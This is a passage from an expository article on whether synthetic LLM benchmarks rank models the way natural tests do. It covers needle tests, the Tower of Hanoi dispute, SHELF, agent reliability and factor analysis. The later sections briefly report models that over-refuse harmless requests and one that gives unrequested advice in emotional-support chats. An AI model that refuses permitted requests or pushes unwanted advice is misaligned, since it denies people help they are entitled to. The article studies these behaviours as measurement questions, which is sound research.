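|---|---|---|---|
| Standard needle, 64,000 tokens | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Needle with distractors, 64,000 tokens | 96.0 | 89.3 | 99.7 |
| HELMET average, 64,000 tokens | 52.9 | 50.7 | 58.7 |
| Standard needle, 128,000 tokens | 91.0 | 89.3 | 94.0 |
| Needle with distractors, 128,000 tokens | 54.3 | 63.3 | 59.7 |
| HELMET average, 128,000 tokens | 44.3 | 48.0 | 52.7 |

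At 64,000 tokens, the standard needle test is saturated: all three scores are so close to the maximum that it can't separate the models. Yet on HELMET's summarisation tasks at the same length, CoPE scored 30.9 and RoPE 11.1. Adding distractors separates the three models, and in the same order as the HELMET average. (Li and colleagues describe both needle tests as near-perfect up to this length, which is hard to square with HardClip's 89.3.)

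At 128,000 tokens, the distractors move HardClip from last place to first, and neither needle test matches HELMET's order. Three versions of one model are far too few to establish which needle test is the better guide, but they do show that the choice of needle test can change which version ranks first.

Scores can also fail to separate models even when they aren't near the maximum. On a task from another benchmark, finding particular numbers in a long list, all three versions scored around 35% at almost every length from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Making a test harder therefore helps only if the extra difficulty affects some models more than others, for reasons related to the ability being tested.

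### The 2025 dispute over puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a test of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers chose puzzles because models may have seen the answers to published maths problems in training, and because a puzzle's size can be set exactly. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

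The team compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, using 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. The ranking depended on puzzle size. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on large ones. As puzzles neared the size at which their scores collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises.

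Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the test. In River Crossing, the boat held three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs, so models scored zero on puzzles that had no solution. For the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move. Thirteen disks need 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. Lawsen also pointed to a replication in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long".

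The token limit can't explain the main result. Most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, and eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and argues that the models chose to stop early. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they were nearly always right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. But asking for a program changes the task as well as the format of the answer, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model can write without working through any moves.

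Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, dropping the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but they kept their main claim. They replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40, long before length could be a problem. Giving the models the solution procedure didn't help. In River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

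Other researchers rebuilt the puzzles to test these explanations. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still failed once there were about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a tool that made each move and displayed the new position, but this didn't delay the collapse.

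The River Crossing results were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. It had little trouble with the two-person boat, which Shojaee and colleagues had used for their three-pair puzzle. But Shojaee and colleagues had tested other models, so the improvement may come from the model rather than the test. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran only ten trials per setting.

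A later experiment suggests another explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) used ten disks throughout, with shuffled labels so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and varied how many moves the model had to list. Accuracy collapsed as the list got longer, in a pattern that fits small random errors accumulating. This can happen even if the model is equally reliable on every move. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves, which is 53% for six disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.6% for nine.

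A constant error rate can't fully explain the failures. Shojaee and colleagues found that in Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. In River Crossing, it could fail by move 4.

The choice of puzzle also affects rankings. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were the only models that didn't collapse at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. Only Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at the fourth level of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs. Newer models may well get further on both.

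The critics were right about the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, where models scored zero because of how the puzzles were built. They were mostly wrong about the Tower of Hanoi, where performance still collapsed after several changes to the test. Rebuilding the puzzle again won't settle whether that collapse is a failure of reasoning, because the answer depends on whether reasoning includes carrying out hundreds of steps without error or only finding the method.

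### Changing the mix of questions when models are nearly tied

Benchmark authors also choose how many questions of each kind to include. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how much this choice affects the ranking of models with almost equal scores. They used five standard benchmarks and answers from thousands of models in families such as Llama and Qwen.

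Some questions favour one family even when the models are equally able overall. Psychologists call this differential item functioning, or DIF. Zheng and Yang estimated it by modelling the log-odds that model m answers question i correctly as

η(i, m) + b(i) + δ(i, f)

where η reflects the model's abilities and how much the question draws on them, b is the question's easiness, and δ is whatever advantage or disadvantage remains for the model's family f. The difference between the largest and smallest δ shows how strongly a question separates the families.

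They then kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences, weighted so that each topic and level of difficulty counted as much as before. They chose the questions using models from one group of owners and ranked the models of another, to avoid choosing questions that suited the models being ranked. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random halves with the same mix of topics and difficulty.

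The overall rankings hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order when there are no ties, was between 0.90 and 0.95. But many pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places:

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed with low-DIF questions | Reversed with random questions (median) |
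|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the order of two nearly tied models was thus almost random once the questions changed. Even using a random half of the questions reversed between 11% and 35% of near ties, so some of these orders were fragile even without considering families. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, and Zheng and Yang don't claim that the reduced sets are better tests. But their result means that a lead of less than a point shouldn't count for much unless it holds when the mix of questions changes. Developers of synthetic benchmarks can check this with little effort by varying how many items they generate from each template.

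However, a ranking that survives such changes may still not hold on a different kind of test, because every version of the benchmark shares the features that nobody changed. A needle test with distractors, for example, still requires the model to find a planted sentence. Amos and colleagues found that self-pretraining almost closed the gap between Transformers and S4 on the Long Range Arena. But it barely changed the gap on Speech Commands, a set of recordings of spoken words, when the models could use only earlier parts of the recording. S4 led by 9.1 points before pretraining and 9.0 points after it.

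## Comparing rankings with benchmarks made by others

To test whether a ranking depends on benchmark features that nobody changed, researchers rank the same models on a benchmark somebody else built.

### How the check works

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) gives an unusually complete example of such a comparison. SHELF is a synthetic benchmark for library cataloguing. Language models wrote its 62,899 documents with the subject, genre, audience and other features specified in advance, which produced oddities such as sermons about biotechnology. In the main task, a model assigns each document to one of 21 subject classes used by the Library of Congress.

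The first step is to choose the models, and any conclusion applies only to models like the ones tested. Bommarito used 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that other programs can compare or classify. The largest has 596 million parameters, so the check can't show how SHELF would rank much bigger ones.

The next step is to run every model on both tests under the same conditions. For comparison with SHELF, Bommarito used 3,016 passages from old books on Project Gutenberg and 4,924 English records from LCSHBench, a benchmark that another researcher made from university library catalogues. SHELF was much easier than either. A simple word-counting classifier, trained and tested within each collection, scored 0.88 on SHELF, 0.51 on Gutenberg and 0.56 on LCSHBench, where 1 is perfect. When Bommarito trained it on SHELF and tested it on Gutenberg, it scored only 0.32. SHELF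 scores are therefore a poor guide to accuracy in a real library, but the ranking of models might still hold.

The third step is to calculate ρ, and the fourth is to put an interval around it. Bommarito drew 24 models at random from the original 24, allowing repeats, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. He then recalculated ρ. He repeated the draw and calculation 2,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This procedure, called bootstrapping, imitates choosing a different panel of models.

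| Collections compared | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF and Gutenberg | 0.870 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| SHELF and LCSHBench | 0.765 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Gutenberg and LCSHBench | 0.958 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

These intervals may be too narrow, because Bommarito resampled individual models and many of them belong to the same family. For example, the panel has three sizes of BGE and three of E5. Models in a family share much of their design and training, so they tend to do well or badly on the same tests, and 24 such models provide less information than 24 unrelated ones. It is safer to resample whole families, so that each draw includes or leaves out all the BGE models together.

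The last step is to compare the result with the agreement between two natural tests, since there is little reason to expect a synthetic test to agree with a natural one better than natural tests agree with each other. Gutenberg and LCSHBench agreed at 0.958, compared with 0.765 for SHELF, so SHELF may be missing something that the natural collections share, although the intervals overlap. If the two natural tests had agreed at only 0.80, SHELF's result would have been about as good as could be expected.

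It helps to translate ρ into places. Rearranging the formula for ρ gives the typical distance (the root mean square) between a model's two ranks:

typical distance = √((1 − ρ)(n² − 1)/6)

For 24 models, a ρ of 0.958 means that a model typically moves 2 places between the two rankings. At 0.870 it moves 3.5 places, and at 0.765 nearly 5.

Bommarito also set a pass mark before seeing most of the results. The subject task had four versions: classifying documents, retrieving them, clustering them, and judging whether two documents share a subject. At least three of the four had to reach a ρ of 0.6 against both natural collections, with an interval entirely above zero. All four did, with values from 0.765 to 0.950. This is better evidence than if he had chosen the threshold afterwards, but he already knew from an earlier, smaller panel that classification would pass. The four versions also reuse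 the same documents and labels, so they aren't four independent confirmations, as he acknowledges. The 0.6 threshold is lenient too, since a version can reach it even if models typically move about 6 places out of 24.

SHELF's documents name their subject class more often than real books do, which could favour models that match words. When Bommarito deleted the words that gave away the labels, scores fell, but the agreement with the Gutenberg and LCSHBench rankings fell only slightly, to 0.831 and 0.748. The ranking by subject therefore doesn't seem to depend much on those words. The outside collections had no comparable labels for genre, audience or the other features, so the rankings on those tasks remain unchecked.

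### Needle tests and realistic long-text tasks

The results for needle tests are less encouraging. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared synthetic tasks with realistic ones on 35 instruction-tuned models, using texts of about 128,000 tokens. The realistic tasks included answering questions about novels, summarising legal documents, ranking search results, and writing answers with citations.

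No synthetic task had an average correlation (ρ) above 0.8 with the realistic tasks. For the standard needle test, no individual correlation was above 0.8. All correlations for RULER's overall score, which averages several kinds of synthetic task, were below 0.85. Needle tests with distractors correlated more strongly with the realistic tasks.

The standard needle test did poorly partly because most models found the needle either every time or almost never. Five of the seven models that Yen and colleagues show side by side scored 100%, but the same five scored between 2.4 and 44.3 out of 100 on writing answers with citations. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the needle only 36% of the time, yet ranked first of the seven at ranking search results and at answering questions from retrieved passages.

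The needle tests may not explain the whole shortfall, because the realistic tasks didn't agree very well with each other either. Writing with citations and learning a new classification scheme from examples in the prompt each correlated poorly with most other tasks, so no single test, synthetic or natural, could closely match the model rankings on all of them.

The best predictor was question answering over retrieved passages. Yen and colleagues built these tasks by hiding a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer among others that a search engine had returned for the same question. This closely resembles a needle test with natural text and good distractors. On one of these datasets, HotpotQA, scores rose almost linearly with scores on questions about novels. Whether the surrounding material could plausibly contain the answer may matter more than whether the text is natural.

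HELMET also has its own recall tasks, mostly harder versions of the needle-in-a-haystack test. Yen and colleagues chose them partly because they correlated well with the realistic tasks. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but the same correlation can't also serve as independent evidence that the chosen tasks predict performance on realistic ones. That would require checking them again with new models or new realistic tasks.

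Needle tasks look more useful for models that read images as well as text. *MMLONGBENCH* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 such models on five kinds of task. The needle tasks include finding a photograph of a given object in an album, and finding, counting or reasoning about items hidden in web pages. These tasks were still hard at 128,000 tokens, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 73.4%.

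In the published scores at that length, results on the needle tasks correlate with results on questions that combine a picture with Wikipedia passages (ρ = 0.78, 21 of the models) and with results on summarising PDF documents (ρ = 0.65, 20 models). These correlations are respectable for a test so easy to generate, but Wang, Yu and colleagues conclude that no single kind of task is a good stand-in for long-context ability as a whole.

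### Photographs and hospital records

The clearest case of scores falling while model rankings hold comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two benchmarks, ImageNet (10,000 new images) and CIFAR-10 (2,000). They drew new photographs from the original sources and gave the people who checked them the original instructions.

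Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But a straight line predicts a model's new score from its old one very well. For ImageNet it is

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percentage points. Because 1.11 is greater than 1, the gaps between models grew slightly. A model 10 points ahead on the old images would be about 11 points ahead on the new ones. This argues against the idea that researchers had simply tuned newer models to the old test set, since those models would then have lost the most.

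The model that ranked first on ImageNet came third on the new test, and the one that ranked fourth came first. The two were 0.4 points apart on ImageNet. On the new test both scored 72.2%, each with a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so the change in their order means very little.

Recht and colleagues tried to copy the original, so theirs is a mild test. In a more ambitious test, ImageNot, Salaudeen and Hardt report that model rankings hold even on a dataset designed to contrast with ImageNet (cited in Pollet and McDermott, 2026, *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*).

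In their own study, Pollet and McDermott examined whether algorithms that make predictions from hospital records can be compared using randomly generated tasks, or whether the comparison requires tasks that doctors care about, which are slow to define. To generate a synthetic task, a program randomly picks a type of medical event and a length of time. The algorithm then uses real patients' records to predict whether the event will occur within that time.

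For each of two intensive-care datasets, MIMIC-IV and NWICU, they trained 12 algorithms on ten generated tasks and ten expert-written ones. Averaging results over each set of ten tasks gave four rankings. They compared two rankings by counting how many pairs of algorithms were in the same order in both, rather than by calculating ρ. Twelve algorithms make 66 pairs, and two unrelated rankings would agree on about half of them.

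Pairwise agreement ranged from 76% to 92% (Kendall's τ of 0.52 to 0.84). On MIMIC-IV, 91% of pairs were ranked the same way with generated tasks as with expert-written ones, so about six of the 66 pairs changed order. The same algorithm came first in all four rankings and the same three came last, with most of the changes among the algorithms in between.

Individual tasks were less predictable than the averages. On a single expert-written task, 15% to 17% of pairs were in the opposite order to the average for their group, compared with 8% to 11% for randomly generated tasks. Randomly generated tasks therefore seem good enough for identifying which algorithms are generally strong, but less good for choosing one to predict, say, kidney failure. But both datasets come from intensive care, and Pollet and McDermott didn't repeat the training with different random starting values, so they can't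 say how much of the disagreement is noise.

### How many models the check needs

A common approximation, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, shows how little a ρ from a handful of models establishes. It first converts ρ into

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

whose standard error is roughly 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval for z, which one then converts back to ρ.

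Suppose that eight models give a ρ of 0.8. Then z = 1.10, the standard error is 1/√5 = 0.45, and the interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.98. In terms of ρ, that is about 0.2 to 0.96. The two benchmarks might be nearly interchangeable or barely related. More models help, but slowly:

| Number of models | Approximate 95% interval when ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 15 | 0.49 to 0.93 |
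| 24 | 0.59 to 0.91 |
| 35 | 0.64 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

The formula was designed for ordinary correlations, and it assumes unrelated models, so the true intervals are probably somewhat wider.

With three models, the standard error is 1/√0, which is undefined, so the method can't be used. Only six orders are possible, so two unrelated tests will agree perfectly one time in six. Li and colleagues scored three versions of Llama-3-8B on both needle tests and HELMET. At 64,000 tokens, the needle tests with distractors ranked them in the same order as HELMET, but this is almost no evidence that the rankings will match for other models.

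Bommarito ran into the problem when comparing two tasks within SHELF, classifying documents by subject and by genre. After nine models, ρ was 0.450, which made the tasks seem to measure rather different things. After all 24, it was 0.815. Fisher's approximation gives an interval of about −0.3 to 0.86 for the first figure, so the two results don't conflict. The first nine were also all small models, which probably lowered ρ further.

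### More distant outside tests

Agreement between rankings should shrink as the outside test becomes less like the original. *AuditRepairBench* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this from AI agents that repair faulty software. The paper starts from the observation that replacing the evaluator, the program or model that grades the repairs, changes the agents' rankings. When only the evaluator changed, and the 60 agents and their tasks stayed the same, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.74 and the median agent moved about three places.

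Hu and colleagues built a score that predicts how unstable each agent's rank will be, then compared the predictions with what happened under four kinds of change:

| Change | Agents | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to their own protocol, planned in advance | 20 | 0.76 |
| Evaluators built by two other teams | 20 | 0.71 |
| Agents selected after they had fixed the protocol | 12 | 0.68 |
| Other platforms | 28 | 0.62 |

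The figures fall steadily, but this ρ compares predicted with observed instability, while the earlier ones compared one capability ranking with another. The agents also differ from row to row, so distance isn't the only thing that changes.

The fall may not be real. Hu and colleagues report margins of only 0.04 to 0.07, which are much too small to account for uncertainty from the choice of agents. Fisher's approximation gives intervals of about 0.48 to 0.90 for the first row and 0.32 to 0.81 for the last. A fall is plausible, and it matches what they found when they tried their detection method on cases that outsiders collected, but four estimates with overlapping intervals aren't enough to establish it.

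It is also hard to predict which outside test will agree better with a benchmark. SHELF agreed better with LCSHBench than with Gutenberg on retrieval (0.898 against 0.813), clustering and pairs, even though SHELF and Gutenberg both use running prose and LCSHBench uses short catalogue records. On classification, SHELF agreed better with Gutenberg.

### Wide panels and the order at the top

For ordinary correlations, a formula shows how much a wide range of model strength inflates agreement. If the correlation is r in a wide panel, and a narrower panel has only a fraction u of the spread in scores on the first test, the correlation in the narrower panel is about

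r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.90 and u = 1/3, r′ is 0.57. The benchmarks are the same in both cases, but r′ is lower because it is easier to rank a weak model below a strong one than to tell two strong ones apart.

The scores that Yen and colleagues published for 22 models at 128,000 tokens show how large the effect can be. Between HELMET's recall tasks and its questions about long documents, ρ is 0.55 for all 22 models but −0.06 for the 14 that scored above 80% on recall. The difference remains without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an outlier with very good recall and the lowest score on the document questions. Leaving it out gives 0.71 for the whole panel and 0.05 for the stronger models. The recall tasks separated models that could handle such long texts from models that couldn't, but among those that could, recall scores did not predict which would answer more questions.

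The effect was milder in SHELF. When Bommarito removed the three weakest models, the lowest of his eight correlations fell from 0.765 to 0.655 (interval 0.22 to 0.93), which still passed his threshold. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the original images, so some of the stability in their rankings must also come from comparing models that were years apart.

Two rankings can have a very high ρ and still completely disagree about the order of the top models. If two rankings of 24 models are identical except that the top five appear in reverse order, the squared differences in rank are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16. These add up to 40, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 40)/(24 × 575) = 0.98. Someone who chose the top model on the wrong benchmark would get the fifth best. In SHELF's subject task, the top twelve entries are all within 0.046 of each other, so their order could easily change. The hospital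 study shows that the top rank can be stable when the leader is far enough ahead, but ρ for a whole panel doesn't distinguish between these cases.

It is natural to think that adding more test items will settle the order. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, explain why this can fail for AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Some models happen to suit some scaffolds better than others. The reliability of a model ranking is

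R = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

where M is the variation in the models' general ability, T the variation from models being better at particular tasks, S the variation from models suiting particular scaffolds, and E everything else. The benchmark has t tasks and s scaffolds. More tasks shrink T/t and E/(t × s), but they leave S/s as it was. If M and S are both 1 and there are two scaffolds, R can never exceed 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, however many tasks there are.

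Hardy and colleagues estimated these quantities for 22 agent benchmarks. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete agents, with each model's scaffold fixed, while for rankings of the underlying models it was between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would help more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75 for rankings meant to cover many kinds of agent task.

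Low reliability also limits how well two benchmarks can agree. If their errors are independent, the expected correlation between their scores is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For two benchmarks that each have a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation is at most 0.5, even if they measure the same ability. A researcher who finds a low correlation between two agent benchmarks should check each one's reliability before concluding that they measure different things.

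Averaging many scores can also hide a large difference in one of them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 49 models on emotional support conversations, using other language models as judges. GPT-5's average over nine qualities was only 0.32 points below GPT-4.1's on a ten-point scale, but its score for knowing when not to give advice was 2.44 points lower. Someone who validated a ranking against the average alone would have concluded that the two models were nearly equal. The gap also depended on the prompt. When GPT-5 was told to listen instead of solving the problem, it gained 3.46 points on that quality and scored higher than GPT-4.1 had with the ordinary prompt.

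## When benchmarks agree for the wrong reason

A synthetic benchmark can agree with an outside one because they share a flaw, such as an answer format that some models handle badly. They can also agree because strong models tend to do well at everything, or because many models share training data or descend from the same earlier model.

### A small multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske separate such causes with a table of correlations between tests that measure several abilities ("traits") in several ways ("methods"). The invented example below covers two abilities (finding information in long texts and solving logic puzzles) and two formats (multiple choice and written answers graded by a language model).

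| | Retrieval, choice | Logic, choice | Retrieval, written | Logic, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, choice | (0.92) | | | |
| Logic, choice | 0.74 | (0.90) | | |
| Retrieval, written | 0.58 | 0.45 | (0.88) | |
| Logic, written | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 | (0.89) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each test's results are on fresh items. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to ergonomics, lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a table. One rule is that the reliabilities should be the highest numbers in the table, as they are here.

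The pairs that test the same ability in different formats correlate at 0.58 and 0.61. These correlations should be higher than those for pairs that share neither ability nor format (0.45 and 0.43), and they are, so the scores reflect the abilities to some extent. They should also be higher than the correlations for pairs that test different abilities in the same format, but they are lower than those, which are 0.74 and 0.70.

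On average, sharing an ability adds about 0.16 to the correlation and sharing a format adds 0.28. Even pairs that share neither correlate at 0.44, probably because some models are better at everything. A researcher with only the two multiple-choice tests would see a correlation of 0.74 and could easily conclude the tests measure the same ability.

### General model strength

In real data, the correlation between unrelated benchmarks is often higher than 0.44. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a median ρ of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A correlation of 0.7 between a new benchmark and an outside one is therefore about typical for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* attributes part of this correlation to the wide range of models.

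Researchers often study this overlap with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied it to 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each being one model at one effort setting. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and a single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models, with one factor accounting for 75% of the total variance.

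Release date explained about half of the variation in Zhu's factor. When Zhu removed the part of every score that release date predicts, the factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so there may have been no drop.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used model size instead of release date. The study analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language tasks. The average ρ between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. One factor explained 72% of the shared variance, and Kearns interprets it as mostly a stand-in for size. In a new statistical model, where size influences the capabilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve, three substantial factors replaced this one,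 explaining 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was an illusion.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size, and it produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). So the curve, rather than the information about size, seems to have split the factor. All three new factors still correlate with size. Kearns's model predicted scores on unseen tasks with a smaller average error than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

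Other researchers start from individual questions, using item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its simplest form, each model m has an ability θ(m), each question i has a difficulty b(i), and the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(m) − b(i))))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is 2 units higher has an 88% chance. Because the formula has separate terms for the model's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, researchers can estimate θ on one benchmark and use it to predict scores on another.

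*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) estimated models' abilities on ten benchmarks to predict how scores improve with computing power. These abilities mostly correlated strongly across benchmarks. The correlation was 0.99 between ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of science questions, while BoolQ, a noisy yes-or-no test, was the exception. The researchers consider this consistent with a single common factor. But their models ranged from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and included partly trained versions, so almost any two tests whose scores improve with training would correlate. The correlations were weaker among 12 larger, fully trained models, but that is too few models to be conclusive.

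### Do the labels on benchmarks matter?

If one general factor explains most scores, it may matter little whether a benchmark is labeled a test of reasoning or of knowledge. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this by running 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety concepts such as bias. Because benchmark creators describe similar aims in different words, the team grouped the benchmarks under 11 shared labels.

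They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM, an earlier benchmark study (unrelated to HELMET), apparently because of formatting. One of these, bAbI, asked for one-word answers, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on those 52.

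Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks with different labels agreed as strongly as those with the same label, with a difference in average ρ of 0.00 once summarisation, which was distinct, was excluded. Agreement with an established reasoning benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a new test measures reasoning in particular. Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less, by 0.29 on average, and many pairs labelled as bias, refusal or safety detection had correlations near or below zero.

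Rankings use only each model's total score, so Desai and colleagues also checked individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that score answers as right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the answers and fitted the formula above to the rest twice, once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They then used each fit to predict the hidden answers and subtracted the AUROC of the one-θ fit from that of the two-θ fit. A difference near zero means that one number per model describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

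| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from a second trait |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both with the same safety label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Adding a second trait helped less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks, so this check also failed to separate reasoning from knowledge.

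The largest gain came from pairing refusal with over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other (ρ = −0.42). A single trait, general caution, could have produced this result by raising one score and lowering the other, which the one-trait version can't represent. The result therefore doesn't prove that refusal and over-refusal are separate traits.

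### Shared format and scoring

Desai and colleagues also looked for effects of format. The average ρ was 0.72 higher between parts of the same benchmark than between different benchmarks about the same group. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, two gender tests by different authors should have agreed better than the gender and race parts of one benchmark.

They then tried to predict the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers that had to match exactly, and free-form answers graded by a language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they distinguished only between model-graded benchmarks and all others, the coefficient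 for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

The second comparison is less convincing than it sounds because grading method and topic overlapped almost completely. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used a language model as the grader, and none of the other benchmarks did. The large coefficient may therefore mostly reflect how refusal differs from reasoning and comprehension, which resemble each other. The one refusal benchmark with multiple-choice questions did group with other multiple-choice tests, as the format explanation predicts, but it is only one benchmark.

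Changing the grader on four benchmarks hardly affected the results, so they don't depend on one grader's quirks. But graders could still share biases with each other and with the models they grade. For this reason, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings as its main standard for judging models' behaviour and language-model ratings only as a secondary one.

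### The relabelling test

To find out whether a particular benchmark has the wrong label, Desai and colleagues calculated

S = (average |ρ| with benchmarks of the proposed concept) − (average |ρ| with other benchmarks of its current concept)

where |ρ| is the size of the correlation, ignoring its sign. A positive S favours the new label. They put an interval around S by resampling whole model families.

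They applied this to BBQ, a popular test of social bias. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks (S = 0.15, interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because, according to the paper's survey of model releases, accuracy on BBQ was the only bias result reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

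The test doesn't relabel every benchmark, since the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench kept its label against three capability concepts, with S between −0.62 and −0.52. But BBQ's accuracy score may track general ability, and reasoning benchmarks may simply measure that ability well. Bias benchmarks also agree so poorly with each other that many capability labels might beat "bias". Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove general ability from their comparisons of different concepts.

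When the team split the models at October 2024, eight of nine findings, including the one about BBQ, held in both the older and newer groups. The ninth, about OR-Bench, went in the same direction but was no longer statistically clear.

### Shared data and model ancestry

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that language models train on overlapping internet text and that developers optimise for known benchmarks. Both can make scores rise together without any shared ability.

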